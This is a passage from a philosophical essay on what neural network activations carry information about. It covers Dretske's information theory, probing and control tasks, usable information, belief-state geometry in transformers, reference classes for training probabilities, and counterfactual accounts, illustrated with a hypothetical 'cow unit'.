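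The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round. An activation with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this limit at a length of about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share an activation. The searches suggest that such collisions are very rare among prompts that people write. The theorem also applies only to activations that come from actual prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the individual operations inside a transformer map different vectors to the same result.

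So given the activation, the exact prompt has a probability of 1. This is awkward for Dretske's definition. The dependence follows lawfully from the architecture and holds however common or rare each prompt is. The activation therefore carries the information that the prompt was this exact string of tokens, and everything else it carries about the text is nested in that. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights. If a state classifies its source by losing information about it, as Dretske said of the speedometer's tone, then a language model's last-token activation, taken as a whole, classifies nothing. This is consistent with the findings of Conklin and colleagues, because their method treats activations that point in similar directions as nearly the same, and whether a model has lost information depends on how finely one distinguishes its activations.

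### Later layers cannot add information

One might still expect deeper layers to hold more information about, say, grammar than the raw sentence does. The data-processing inequality rules this out. For any property Z and any function g,

I(Z; g(h)) ≤ I(Z; h).

Anyone who has h can compute g(h), so g(h) contains no information about Z that h lacks. Each layer of a network is a function of the layer before, so information about Z cannot increase from input to output.

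Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the inequality to question a whole line of research on what BERT knows about grammar. Let S be a sentence, BERT(S) the activations it produces, and Z a grammatical property such as a word's part of speech. If no two sentences produce the same activations, there is an inverse function that turns the activations back into the sentence. Then

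I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Z; S).

The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's activations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, which can be shown without running BERT. A perfect decoder of those activations would measure a property of English, not of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that each sentence produces unique activations, because the probability of two sentences sharing the same ones would be zero. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved this for the decoder-only models that most chatbots use, but BERT is not one of these.

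### What a probe's loss can prove

In practice decoders are imperfect, and researchers have turned this to their advantage. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation h and gives a probability q(z | h) for each possible value z of the property. They then test it on inputs that it has not seen. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q(z | h) for the correct values, so a probe that gives the right answer a probability of one half every time has a loss of one bit. This average can never fall below the conditional entropy H(Z | h), because no probe can do better than to know the true probabilities. Therefore

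I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − (the probe's expected loss).

For the cow unit, let Z be whether the photograph shows a cow, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A probe that gives a cow a probability of 0.9 when the unit is on and 0.025 when it is off has a loss of 0.23 bits. Subtracting that loss from the entropy gives 0.49 bits, which is all the information the unit carries about Z. An overconfident probe that gives 0.99 and 0.01 instead has a loss of 0.28 bits, which establishes only that the unit carries at least 0.44 bits. A bad probe can therefore understate the information, but it can overstate it only through sampling error on a small test set.

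Harding turns this bound into a test of the first criterion for representation. A pattern of activations carries information about a property if and only if one can find a probe for it whose average loss on unseen inputs is below some threshold. The test applies to the pattern because a single activation, considered alone, has no mutual information with anything. For a single activation, Harding instead measures the certainty of a given probe's prediction as negative entropy. With the well-calibrated probe, the unit is more informative about cows when it is off than when it is on, because a prediction of 0.025 is more certain than one of 0.9. A horse that turns the unit on yields as much information about "cow" as a cow does, because the measure ignores whether the prediction is true.

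If the goal is a low loss, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend. They trained such probes in eleven languages, comparing a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT's activations and to 0.39 with fastText. In six languages, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. But BERT's activation for a word determines which word it is, and hence its fastText vector, so the activation must carry at least as much information as the vector. The probes therefore did not extract all the information in BERT's activations.

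### Control tasks

A powerful probe raises the opposite worry, that its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the activations encode. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which the word kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these meaningless tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

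Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe, which bases its answer on weighted sums of the activation's numbers, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second could have learned nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity, the gap between the two scores, can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6%, but its selectivity there was 31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first.

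Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity as a criterion. They argue that mutual information does not distinguish a probe that learns a task from an activation that encodes the answer. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives another reason to doubt this criterion. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of using a separate classifier, reached 74% on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method itself contributes very little. A high score on a control task may therefore not come entirely from the probe.

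Control tasks can still distinguish between competing descriptions of what a probe has found, if they are used carefully. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and trains probes to predict which of them will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes, on two models, did better than this control, so they were detecting something besides position.

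### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the limits of the decoder part of the definition. Choose a family V of permitted decoders, for example all linear probes. Let H_V(Z | h) be the lowest expected loss that any member of V can achieve when it reads h, and H_V(Z) the lowest it can achieve without reading anything. The usable information is

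I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h).

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message that has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message makes it useful without adding any mutual information.

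A tiny network shows the same thing with exact numbers. Its inputs are two bits, a and b, each set by a fair coin toss. The property of interest is their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The first layer's activation is the pair (a, b). The second layer has one unit that computes AND (1 if both bits are 1) and one that computes OR (1 if at least one bit is 1).

| a | b | AND | OR | XOR |
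|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR has an entropy of one bit, and (a, b) determines it, so the first layer carries one bit about it. A linear probe extracts none of this. It computes a score, w₁a + w₂b + c, and turns it into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)). To do well, it needs high scores in the second and third rows and low scores in the first and fourth. But both pairs of scores have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c. Moving the scores away from zero can therefore lower the loss in some rows only by raising it more in others, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The probe does best when it gives a probability of 0.5 in every row, for a loss of one bit.

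The task is easy from the second layer because XOR equals OR minus AND. The score 10 × (OR − AND) − 5 is +5 when the XOR is 1 and −5 when it is 0, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.993. The loss is 0.01 bits, so usable information rises from 0 bits at the first layer to 0.99 bits at the second. Larger weights would bring it arbitrarily close to 1 bit. Mutual information with the XOR is 1 bit at both layers, but mutual information with the input falls from 2 bits to 1.5 because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations in the second layer.

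The layer's content also changes under Dretske's rule. When the second layer has AND off and OR on, the most specific fact it carries about the two bits is that exactly one of them is 1, which is the XOR in digital form. But this change depends on the loss of half a bit. Suppose the second layer also passed on a and b, much as a transformer adds each layer's result to the existing activation instead of replacing it. No information would be lost, so the most specific fact would still be the exact values of a and b, yet a linear probe would extract the XOR just as easily as before. Measuring usable information therefore shows what the layer has done even where Dretske's rule does not, as in language models, which preserve the whole prompt.

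Usable information is also easier to estimate. For a suitably simple family V, Xu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a large amount of total information can still be of little use when the activation encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form. A related measure, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of effort to reach its accuracy gets a worse score, so the measure doesn't need a sharp boundary between permitted and forbidden decoders.

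### Chance similarity in large activations

Activations with many numbers can also seem to carry information they don't. The clearest results concern comparisons between models, such as those behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider two models whose activations, with d₁ and d₂ numbers each, are statistically independent. On n inputs, with every number scaled to a variance of 1, the squared covariances between the two sets of activations add up on average to d₁d₂/(n − 1), even though the true covariances are all zero. This inflates common similarity scores, so wider models look more alike even if their activations are unrelated. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

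Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly re-pair the inputs, for instance by matching each picture with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They count similarity as real only if it is above a level that shuffled data rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between a pair's score on a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of how far two models share the same ten nearest neighbours for each input, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that such measures give different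 results because they use different standards for what counts as alignment, and that overlap between neighbours is among the weakest of these standards.

These results are about pairs of models, but probes face a similar problem. A linear probe that reads d numbers can fit any yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 examples, barring special coincidences. With 4,096 numbers per activation, it could fit the cow labels on all 1,000 of our photographs even if someone had assigned them by tossing a coin. Testing the probe on new photographs exposes this. A researcher who searches thousands of units for the one that best matches "cow" also needs to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search.

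### Does choosing the decoder choose the content?

Usable information depends on V, the set of allowed decoders, and the activation itself doesn't determine which V to use. For linear probes, the pair (a, b) carries no usable information about the XOR. If probes can also multiply a by b, they can extract nearly the whole bit, since XOR equals a + b − 2ab. A sceptic could object that choosing the decoders decides what the activation carries, and Chater made a similar point about the conditions that Dretske holds fixed.

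Harding answers that the rest of the network narrows the choice of probes. Probes are proxies for the ways the downstream layers could decode an activation, so a probe far more powerful than those layers is irrelevant. Harding suggests that plausible proxies are linear and no larger than they need to be. There is good reason to require linearity, because each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. But two layers together can compute the XOR of a and b, so the network can decode information that a linear probe cannot. Harding treats exactly which probes qualify as an open problem. Two further questions are whether the network does decode the information and whether a decoder can replace a receiver who knows things.

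Choosing V does not determine an activation's content. V restricts how a probe may read the activation, but the researcher still decides what to probe for. A probe can extract usable information from the cow unit about both "cow" and "cow or horse". Restricting the decoder probably rules out the exact prompt as the content of a language model's last-token activation, since a simple probe is unlikely to recover a long text from it. But A, the set of images that turn the cow unit on, remains a candidate for that unit's content, because nothing about a photograph is easier to decode from the unit than whether the photograph belongs to A.

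## Which probabilities fix the content: those of training, of use or of the test set?

The numbers for the cow unit all came from one collection of 1,000 photographs, and another collection would have given different numbers. To decide which collection should count, we first need to know what kind of probability the accounts require. Philosophers disagreed about that long before anyone applied these accounts to networks.

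### Loewer's objection to inverse probabilities

A forward probability is the probability of a signal given its source, like P(on | cow), and an inverse probability is the probability of the source given the signal, like P(cow | on). Dretske's definition of information requires inverse probabilities. In 1983 Barry Loewer objected that none of the usual interpretations of probability provides inverse probabilities that suit Dretske's purposes.

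Probabilities can be interpreted as someone's degrees of belief, but Dretske cannot use that interpretation because he wants to explain belief and knowledge in terms of information. They can also be interpreted as frequencies, but a correlation can hold without exception by coincidence, and Dretske denies that coincidences carry information. That leaves propensities, which are the tendencies of a physical set-up to produce various outcomes. A cow in front of the camera may well tend to turn the unit on, but the unit's being on has no tendency to produce a cow, because what the photograph shows is already settled by then.

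Paul Humphreys showed in 1985 that this is more than an oddity of wording. Suppose that the engineers' way of gathering photographs gives each one a propensity of 0.2 to show a cow. Nothing the unit does later can alter that, so the propensity for a cow, given that the unit is on, should still be 0.2. But Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, gives

P(cow | on) = P(on | cow) × P(cow) / P(on) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.9.

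Inverse propensities would therefore violate the probability calculus.

Hilmi Demir answered in 2008 that an account based on mutual information does not need inverse probabilities, because the formula can be written with forward ones:

I(Z; h) = Σ P(z) P(h | z) log₂[P(h | z) / P(h)].

Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin avoid Loewer's problem by defining information through counterfactuals. They replied that a symmetric quantity cannot capture aboutness because it cannot explain why smoke is a sign of fire rather than the reverse.

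They are right that mutual information does not determine which of the two is the signal. In a network, though, the order of processing does, and Demir's rewriting is then useful. It also works for the individual log ratios, which are symmetric too. But forward probabilities are not enough to calculate P(on). That also requires the base rates, which are the proportions of cows, horses and other things among the photographs, and these can't be derived from how likely a cow is to turn the unit on.

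### Counting the training set

Because a network's training set is finite, P(cow | on) can be defined as a proportion within it, here 180/200, without appealing to propensities or anyone's beliefs. But the same is true of any other finite collection of photographs, so we need a reason to think that the proportion in the training set is the one that fixes the content.

Ruth Millikan illustrated this reference class problem with bacteria that steer by tiny internal magnets. Following the magnetic field north takes them down, away from oxygen, in the northern hemisphere, but up in the southern hemisphere. The probability that there is less oxygen in the direction the magnets point therefore depends on whether we count the bacteria of one hemisphere, of the whole ocean or of some arbitrary patch of sea. Millikan proposed counting the samples that the animal or species using the signal has encountered,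 which Scarantino considers a promising start. For a network, these samples are presumably the training examples, and engineers often have the complete list.

Counting still fails for signals that did not occur in training. This hardly matters for a unit with two states, but a new prompt almost certainly produces an activation in a language model that no training example produced. The frequency of any source given that exact activation is then 0/0, which is undefined. Millikan raised a related worry about one-off events, such as the fizzing of a particular bomb that is about to explode. Scarantino answers that the relevant probability is the degree of belief that the available data make rational, rather than a frequency. Once the signal and the background data are fixed, this probability does not depend on what anyone actually believes.

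This would make the training set part of the evidence, rather than the set whose proportions are the probabilities. It handles new activations but, as Scarantino acknowledges, gives up Dretske's aim of making information independent of any potential interpreter. It also requires a rule for getting from the training examples to cases unlike any of them, which a list of frequencies does not provide.

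### From the world to the pixels, and from the pixels to the unit

Two links connect a cow to the cow unit, one from the scene to the photograph and one from the photograph to the unit. The weights completely determine the second link, so only the first is statistical. Saying that 90% of cows turn the unit on means that 90% of the cow photographs in this collection belong to A, the set of images that turn it on. Photographs of the same cows at dusk might give a quite different percentage.

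Dretske's demand for lawful dependence therefore gives different results for the two links. His example is a thermometer in his room that reads 72°F. It carries information about the temperature of his room but not of yours, even if both are at 72°F, because only the temperature in his room affects the reading. The unit depends on its input image at least as strictly, so it carries the information that the image is in A. But no law prevents a painting or computer-generated image that doesn't come from a real animal from being in A. If we insist on a law, the unit carries information about images and perhaps none about animals.

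Frequencies can relate the unit's activation to the animals themselves, but they also reflect accidents of the collection. Suppose that every cow and horse in the collection happened to be standing on grass. P(grass | on) would be 1, just like P(cow or horse | on). Dretske discusses a similar case, in which all the spheres in some domain happen to be plastic. A brain state can then depend on an object's being spherical without depending in the same way on its being plastic, so it carries the information that the object is spherical but not that it is plastic. Frequencies cannot show this difference when the two properties always occur together in the data.

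By 1988, Scarantino reports, Dretske required only that something, lawful or not, explain why the correlation persists. The link from cows to the unit has a fair chance of meeting this condition, because the shape of cows and the optics of cameras explain why photographs of cows keep falling in A. Nothing similar explains why cows make up a fifth of the photographs, since the engineers may simply have chosen that proportion. Scarantino drops the condition entirely. If all the coins in someone's pocket happen to be silver, then for anyone who knows this, the fact that a coin came from the pocket carries the information that it is silver. The correlation is merely unreliable, because it may not hold for the next coin. On this view, a training set of any composition yields information, and whether that information holds elsewhere is a separate question.

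### The same unit with fewer cows

Much depends on the base rates. Suppose the same unit still responds to 90% of cows, 10% of horses and nothing else, but is now shown 10 cows, 390 horses and 600 other things. It turns on for 9 cows and 39 horses.

| | 200 cows, 200 horses, 600 others | 10 cows, 390 horses, 600 others |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cow when the unit is on | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Probability of a horse when the unit is on | 0.1 | 0.81 |
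| Ratio to the base rate, cow | 4.5 | 18.75 |
| Ratio to the base rate, horse | 0.5 | 2.08 |
| Log ratios for cow, horse and neither | ⟨+2.17, −1, −∞⟩ | ⟨+4.23, +1.06, −∞⟩ |
| Bits shared with "Is there a cow?" | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Bits shared with "Is there a cow or a horse?" | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Dretske's account still gives the same result, because everything that turns the unit on is a cow or a horse, and the prior probability of a cow or a horse is still 0.4. Skyrms's propositional content, the disjunction of the states that the signal leaves possible, is also unchanged.

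The vectors of Skyrms and Isaac do change. The entry for horse changes sign, because the on state used to be evidence against a horse and is now evidence for one. On Scarantino's account both parts of the content change, and for the cow they move in opposite directions. The on state now raises the probability of a cow by a much larger factor than before, but only to 0.19.

Usher's account still gives "cow", because cows turn the unit on more dependably than anything else does, and a cow is still more probable when the unit is on than when it is off. For a unit with only two states, no change in the base rates can alter the content it gives, because whatever turns the unit on most dependably is always more common among the photographs that turn it on than among the rest, provided the collection contains both it and something else. Heemskerk's criterion selects the candidate with the most mutual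 information. Among "cow", "horse" and "cow or horse", the selection changes from "cow" to "cow or horse".

So if the engineers install the network at a riding stable, several accounts imply that the unit's content changes even though nothing inside the network does. The stable's probabilities are the right ones for guessing what is in front of its camera, and they favor betting on a horse when the unit turns on. But to explain why the unit responds to horses at all, we should look at the examples that shaped its weights. Dretske also ties the content of a belief to a period of learning, not later use. And if the probabilities of use fixed content, a researcher couldn't say what the unit represents until somebody decided where to install the network.

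The probabilities of a test set are less plausible candidates for fixing content than those of training or use, because researchers choose the test set for their own purposes. Suppose a researcher tests the unit on 500 photographs of cows and 500 with no animal in them. It turns on for 450 of the cow photographs and none of the others, so P(cow | on) is 1 and "cow" passes the numerical part of Dretske's test. We learn little about the unit from this result, because the researcher got it by leaving out horses, which also turn the unit on.

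### Activations that encode inverse probabilities

With photographs, the 0.9 for P(cow | on) comes from counting, and nothing suggests that it appears anywhere inside the network. But experiments with artificial data have found networks whose activations do encode inverse probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated the data with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that are always in one of a few hidden states. At each step, the process emits a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, all with fixed probabilities. The network receives only the tokens.

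One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that belongs to its state with probability 0.85, or one of the other two letters, each with probability 0.075.

An observer who knows this rule can work out how probable each hidden state is from the letters so far. The observer starts with 1/3 for each state. After an A, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, the observer first allows for a possible move, which gives about 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11. Multiplying these by the chance of a B in each state (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescaling so that they add up to 1 gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The literature calls such a set of probabilities a belief state, though the term does not imply that anyone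 believes anything. All the belief states that Mess3 can produce form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per activation to predict the next letter. They used linear regression to look for the belief states in its activations, and found a flat, two-dimensional slice of the final layer's activations that closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

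In Mess3, different belief states always give different predictions for the next letter, so the network might have been encoding only its predictions. A second process rules out that explanation. It emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. An observer who does not know where in the cycle the sequence started can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between belief states, as the network encoded them, matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For distances between next-bit predictions, the R² was only 0.31. However, the belief states for this process could be recovered only from the activations of all the layers together.

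These are the inverse probabilities, from the letters back to the hidden state, that Loewer found hard to interpret. Here they have definite values, because the program that generates the data specifies both the forward probabilities and the starting ones. They also give the activation its content on the probabilistic accounts. If an activation determines the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the activation is the corresponding number in the belief state. After A and B, Skyrms's vector for the three hidden states is therefore ⟨+0.09, +0.83, −2.67⟩, and a linear probe can recover the probabilities used to calculate it from the activation. On Dretske's definition, however, the same activation carries no information about which state the process is in, because every sequence of letters leaves all three states possible, so no state or pair of states ever has a probability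 of 1.

The result is limited because infinitely many hidden Markov models generate exactly the same sequences with the same probabilities, so the network cannot learn from the training data which of them produced the letters. Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent the states of a minimal model, which distinguishes pasts only if they lead to different expectations about the future. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) similarly describes the geometry as reflecting correlations in the data, and cites two studies from 2025 that also found this geometry. Training therefore seems to fix how the probabilities are related to one another and to future tokens, but it does not fix what the hidden states are if two different mechanisms would have produced the same text.

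### Changing only the training statistics

A more direct test of whether training fixes these probabilities is to train two networks on different statistics and show them the same text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, did this with text closer to English. An existing language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations at every token in one of eight unrelated directions. The current direction was the hidden state. It stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Since the program could calculate how each direction changed the model's word choices, Jerpelea could compute the exact belief state at each token.

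A new, smaller model trained on these documents encoded the belief states with an R² of 0.49. Another model, trained on text with the same eight directions but with random switches to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the ring documents. The two models did equally well before a document's first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help. Only the first model arranged the eight states in a ring. The true order fitted that model's average activations better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, even when Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch.

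So the training statistics affected how the models encoded identical documents. But the gap between 0.49 and 0.41 is small, and the document's own words evidently determined most of the encoding. The ring was not the dominant pattern either. It accounted for 38% of the variation among the eight averages in the layer Jerpelea reports.

### Processes that occur only in the prompt

Large language models can also pick up new statistics without further training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these processes for the study, so these are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states of the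 process in the prompt, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. When Balcells and colleagues altered the activations to encode a different belief state, the predictions moved towards those appropriate to it. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

These figures warrant caution, partly because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predicted well. For three of the four families of processes, probes also scored surprisingly high when the letters had little or no structure, though they usually scored higher on the real processes. The effects on prediction might also come from the part of the belief state that concerns only the next letter.

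Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who wants to fix content by counting training examples. The processes had a frequency of about zero in the training data, yet the activations appear to encode their probabilities. A defender of the training distribution can reply that the data mix text from many sources, and that a model learns to infer from the prompt which kind of source produced it. Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users in this way, as separate components of one large process. The prompt is then part of the signal, and a single distribution covers everything. But this distribution has to assign probabilities to sources that never occurred in training, and those probabilities depend on the network's architecture and the training algorithm as well as the data. Loewer's objection had looked easy to escape because the probabilities were counts, which they no longer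 are.

### Models trained in several stages

Most language models do not have a single training distribution. Engineers first train them on a huge body of text, then on a much smaller set of conversations and worked examples. They often then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score well.

Suppose the cow network is trained first on the original 1,000 photographs and then on the 1,000 that contain only 10 cows, and the unit's response rates stay the same throughout. P(cow | on) is 0.9 for the first stage and 0.19 for the second. If we pool the photographs, the unit is on for 189 cows and 59 horses, so P(cow | on) is 0.76. If training went through the first set once and the second set ten times, and we count each photograph as often as training used it, P(cow | on) is 0.40. The definition of conditional probability does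 not determine which of these numbers to use.

Counting every example equally would give the later stages of a language model's training almost no weight, although they can change its behaviour a great deal. Counting only the last stage would ignore the text from which the model learned most of what it can do. It would be more reasonable to count the examples that shaped the unit. If the second stage barely altered the weights that feed the unit, the first stage's examples are the better choice. But that choice depends on the unit's causal history, and the probabilities play a role only after someone has made it.

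Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because the model's outputs partly determine its later inputs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory of belief states to such cases by calculating the probabilities of hidden states from an agent's past actions as well as its observations. Because of this feedback, the training distribution depends on how the model behaved at each point during training. To calculate P(source | activation) for the finished network, a researcher would have to choose between the inputs that earlier versions of the model led to and those that the finished version would lead to.

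## What content does an activation have if content is a matter of counterfactuals?

The probabilistic accounts need a collection of photographs to count. A counterfactual concerns one photograph at a time, because it is about what the unit would have done if this photograph had not shown a cow. Cohen and Meskin built a definition of information on such statements in *An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information* (2006), partly to escape Loewer's objection to inverse probabilities. They call it (S*):

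x's being F carries information about y's being G if and only if it is non-vacuously true that, if y were not G, x would not have been F.

For the cow unit, x is the unit, F is being on, y is the photograph and G is showing a cow. The unit must actually be on and the photograph must actually show a cow, so when a photograph of a horse turns the unit on, its activation cannot carry the information that the photograph shows a cow.

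(S*) includes the word "non-vacuously" because the standard semantics counts a counterfactual as true whenever its "if" clause is impossible. Without that word, the unit would always carry the information that 7 is prime. Dretske's definition excludes such facts too, but it also excludes the fact that the input is a photograph. Under (S*), the unit can carry that information, since the input could have been a drawing. Whether it does depends on whether a drawing of the same cow would have left the unit off.

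### The closest case in which things are otherwise

(S*) needs a rule for deciding which counterfactuals are true. The most popular one among philosophers is the one Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, it orders possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by how close they are to the actual one. "If A were the case, C would be the case", written A > C, is true if C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. (S*) requires ¬p > ¬r, where p stands for the source, r for the signal, and ¬ means "not".

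Only the closest worlds where the "if" clause is true matter, so adding to that clause can make a true counterfactual false. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race" can be true, while "If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have won the race" is false. In the closest worlds where I am an Olympic athlete, my leg is fine.

Loewer had already proposed a counterfactual definition in 1983, on which a signal carries the information that p if p would have to have been the case were the signal to occur. This is a backtracking conditional, which runs from an effect back to its cause, whereas (S*) runs from the photograph to the unit. Cohen and Meskin were happy to treat their definition as a notational variant of Loewer's, but under closest-world semantics the two can differ, because A > C does not entail ¬C > ¬A. Suppose Boris stayed away from a party to avoid Olga,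 who went in the hope of seeing him. If Boris had gone, Olga would have gone, but it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone.

Loewer's conditional is also too easy to satisfy if we read it in the ordinary way. Stalnaker and Lewis hold that the actual world is closer to itself than any other world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains that A > C is then true whenever A and C are both true. If the unit is on and the photographer took the picture on a Tuesday, it would follow that if the unit were on, the picture would have been taken on a Tuesday. Loewer's phrase "would have to have been" must somehow rule this out. (S*) avoids the problem because its "if" clause is false of the actual case.

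### Editing one photograph

One of the 180 cow photographs that turn the unit on shows a cow standing side-on in a meadow. We can change one thing in the picture, run the network again and measure the unit's activation. The results might be as follows.

| Change to the photograph | Unit afterwards | Verdict, if no smaller change would do |
|---|---|---|
| A horse in the same pose replaces the cow | Off | The unit carries the information that there is a cow |
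| A beach replaces the meadow | On | The unit does not carry the information that there is a meadow |

If every animal in the collection stands on grass, frequencies cannot separate cows from grass, but moving one cow to a beach can.

Suppose we replace the cow with a horse in all 180 photographs, and these horses turn the unit on as often as the horses in the collection do, which is one time in ten. The unit then goes off for 162 of the edited photographs and stays on for 18. If the edited photographs are the closest ones without a cow, then in 162 cases the unit's being on for the original carries the information that there is a cow, and in the other 18 it does not. Yet the unit may have produced exactly the same number for an original from each group. So on the counterfactual account, the information an activation value carries is not fixed but depends on what would have happened in the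 particular case.

P(cow | on) is 0.9 throughout, so the counterfactual can hold even when the probability is below 1. Cohen and Meskin regard this as an advantage over Dretske's definition. Under the counterfactual definition, the verdict on a given photograph also doesn't depend on how common cows are. At the riding stable, where P(cow | on) is only 0.19, replacing the cow in the same picture with the same horse still turns the unit off.

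However, the content this account gives an activation depends heavily on how finely we describe the signal. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give a language model different last-token activations. Let F be "having exactly this activation". Any change to the prompt would then have made the activation different, so the activation carries every fact about the prompt that could have been otherwise, including the number of commas. Dretske's definition had the same result. To pick out only some of these facts as the activation's content, a defender of (S*) has to choose a coarser F, such as exceeding a threshold or lying in a certain region.

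### Does the account preserve conjunctions?

Dretske rejected probability thresholds below 1 partly because a signal could then carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. The same objection fails against the counterfactual account, although Demir raises it in *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities* (2008).

Suppose the unit's being on carries the information that there is a cow and also the information that the scene is outdoors. In symbols, with B for "cow" and C for "outdoors", ¬B > ¬r and ¬C > ¬r are both true. A photograph needs to differ from the original in only one of these respects to make "B and C" false, so the closest photographs that make it false are among the closest without a cow or the closest that are not outdoors. The unit is off in both groups, so its being on also carries the information that B and C. A horse indoors might turn the unit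 on, but that photograph differs in both respects and is usually further away.

Cohen and Meskin's answer to Demir is therefore correct given closest-world semantics, but that semantics is open to question on this point. *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals* (Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants saw a diagram of a hallway light with a switch at each end. The light is on whenever the switches are in the same position, and both are currently up. Each participant judged one of several sentences. "If switch A was down, the light would be off" was judged true by 66%, and the same sentence about switch B by 65%. Only 22% accepted that the light would be off if the switches "were not both up". Most people seem to have considered the case where both switches are down, which closest-world semantics should exclude because it changes more than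 the sentence requires.

Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, replicated the main effects with a simpler scenario but traced them to the explicit "not" in the sentences. They found their results consistent with the principle Cohen and Meskin need, and kept the idea of minimal change. Cohen and Meskin could also reply that they are defining a technical notion, so they can stipulate which semantics it uses.

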